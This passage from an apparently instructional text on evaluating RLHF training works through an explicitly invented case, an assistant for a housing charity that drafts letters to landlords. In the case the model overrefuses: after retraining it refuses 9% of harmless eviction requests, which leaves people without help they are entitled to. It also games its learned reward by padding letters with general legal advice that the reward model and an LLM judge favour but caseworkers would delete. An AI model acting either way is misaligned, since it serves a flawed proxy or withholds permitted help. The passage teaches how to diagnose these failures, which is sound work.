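| Results change with the seed | Training is stable, and the evaluation is large enough | Evaluate the same checkpoint again, then train with more seeds |
| Results change with the order of stages | Later stages preserve what earlier ones taught | Run both orders with the same data and several seeds |

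Several conditions can fail together, so the table is a guide to where to look first. It is usually best to start with the check that takes the least work, which is often reading the answers.

### An invented example

In a fictional case, a housing charity trains an assistant to draft letters to landlords. The learned reward rises throughout 900 steps of training, and a language-model judge prefers the trained model's letters, which are 45% longer, to the SFT model's in 64% of 1,000 comparisons. But when caseworkers judge 600 pairs, they prefer the trained model's letters only 51% of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points.

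The automatic judge disagrees with the caseworkers, so the team checks the pairs on which the reward model and the caseworkers differ. The judge agrees with the reward model on 78% of them, and the team stops relying on the judge. The caseworkers then compare the SFT model's ordinary letters with its best-of-16 letters, each the one the reward model scores highest out of 16. They prefer the best-of-16 letters 60% of the time, so the reward model's scores can evidently be used to pick better letters from those the SFT model writes.

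The caseworkers compared 600 pairs of letters and preferred the one from step 300 to the one from step 900 in 58% of them. This suggests that training went on too long. The later letters contain long passages of general legal advice, which the reward model scores highly but the caseworkers would delete.

The team collects 2,000 comparisons of letters from recent checkpoints, including many in which the longer letter is worse. They retrain the reward model, start again from the SFT model and stop after 400 steps. On 1,000 new prompts, caseworkers prefer the new model to the SFT model 61% of the time. They prefer it 54% of the time to a model given further SFT on the same budget. The margin of error on that second figure is 3 points, so RLHF has probably helped, though perhaps only slightly. The new model refuses 9% of harmless requests about eviction, up from 2%, and the team decides to fix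 that before releasing it.
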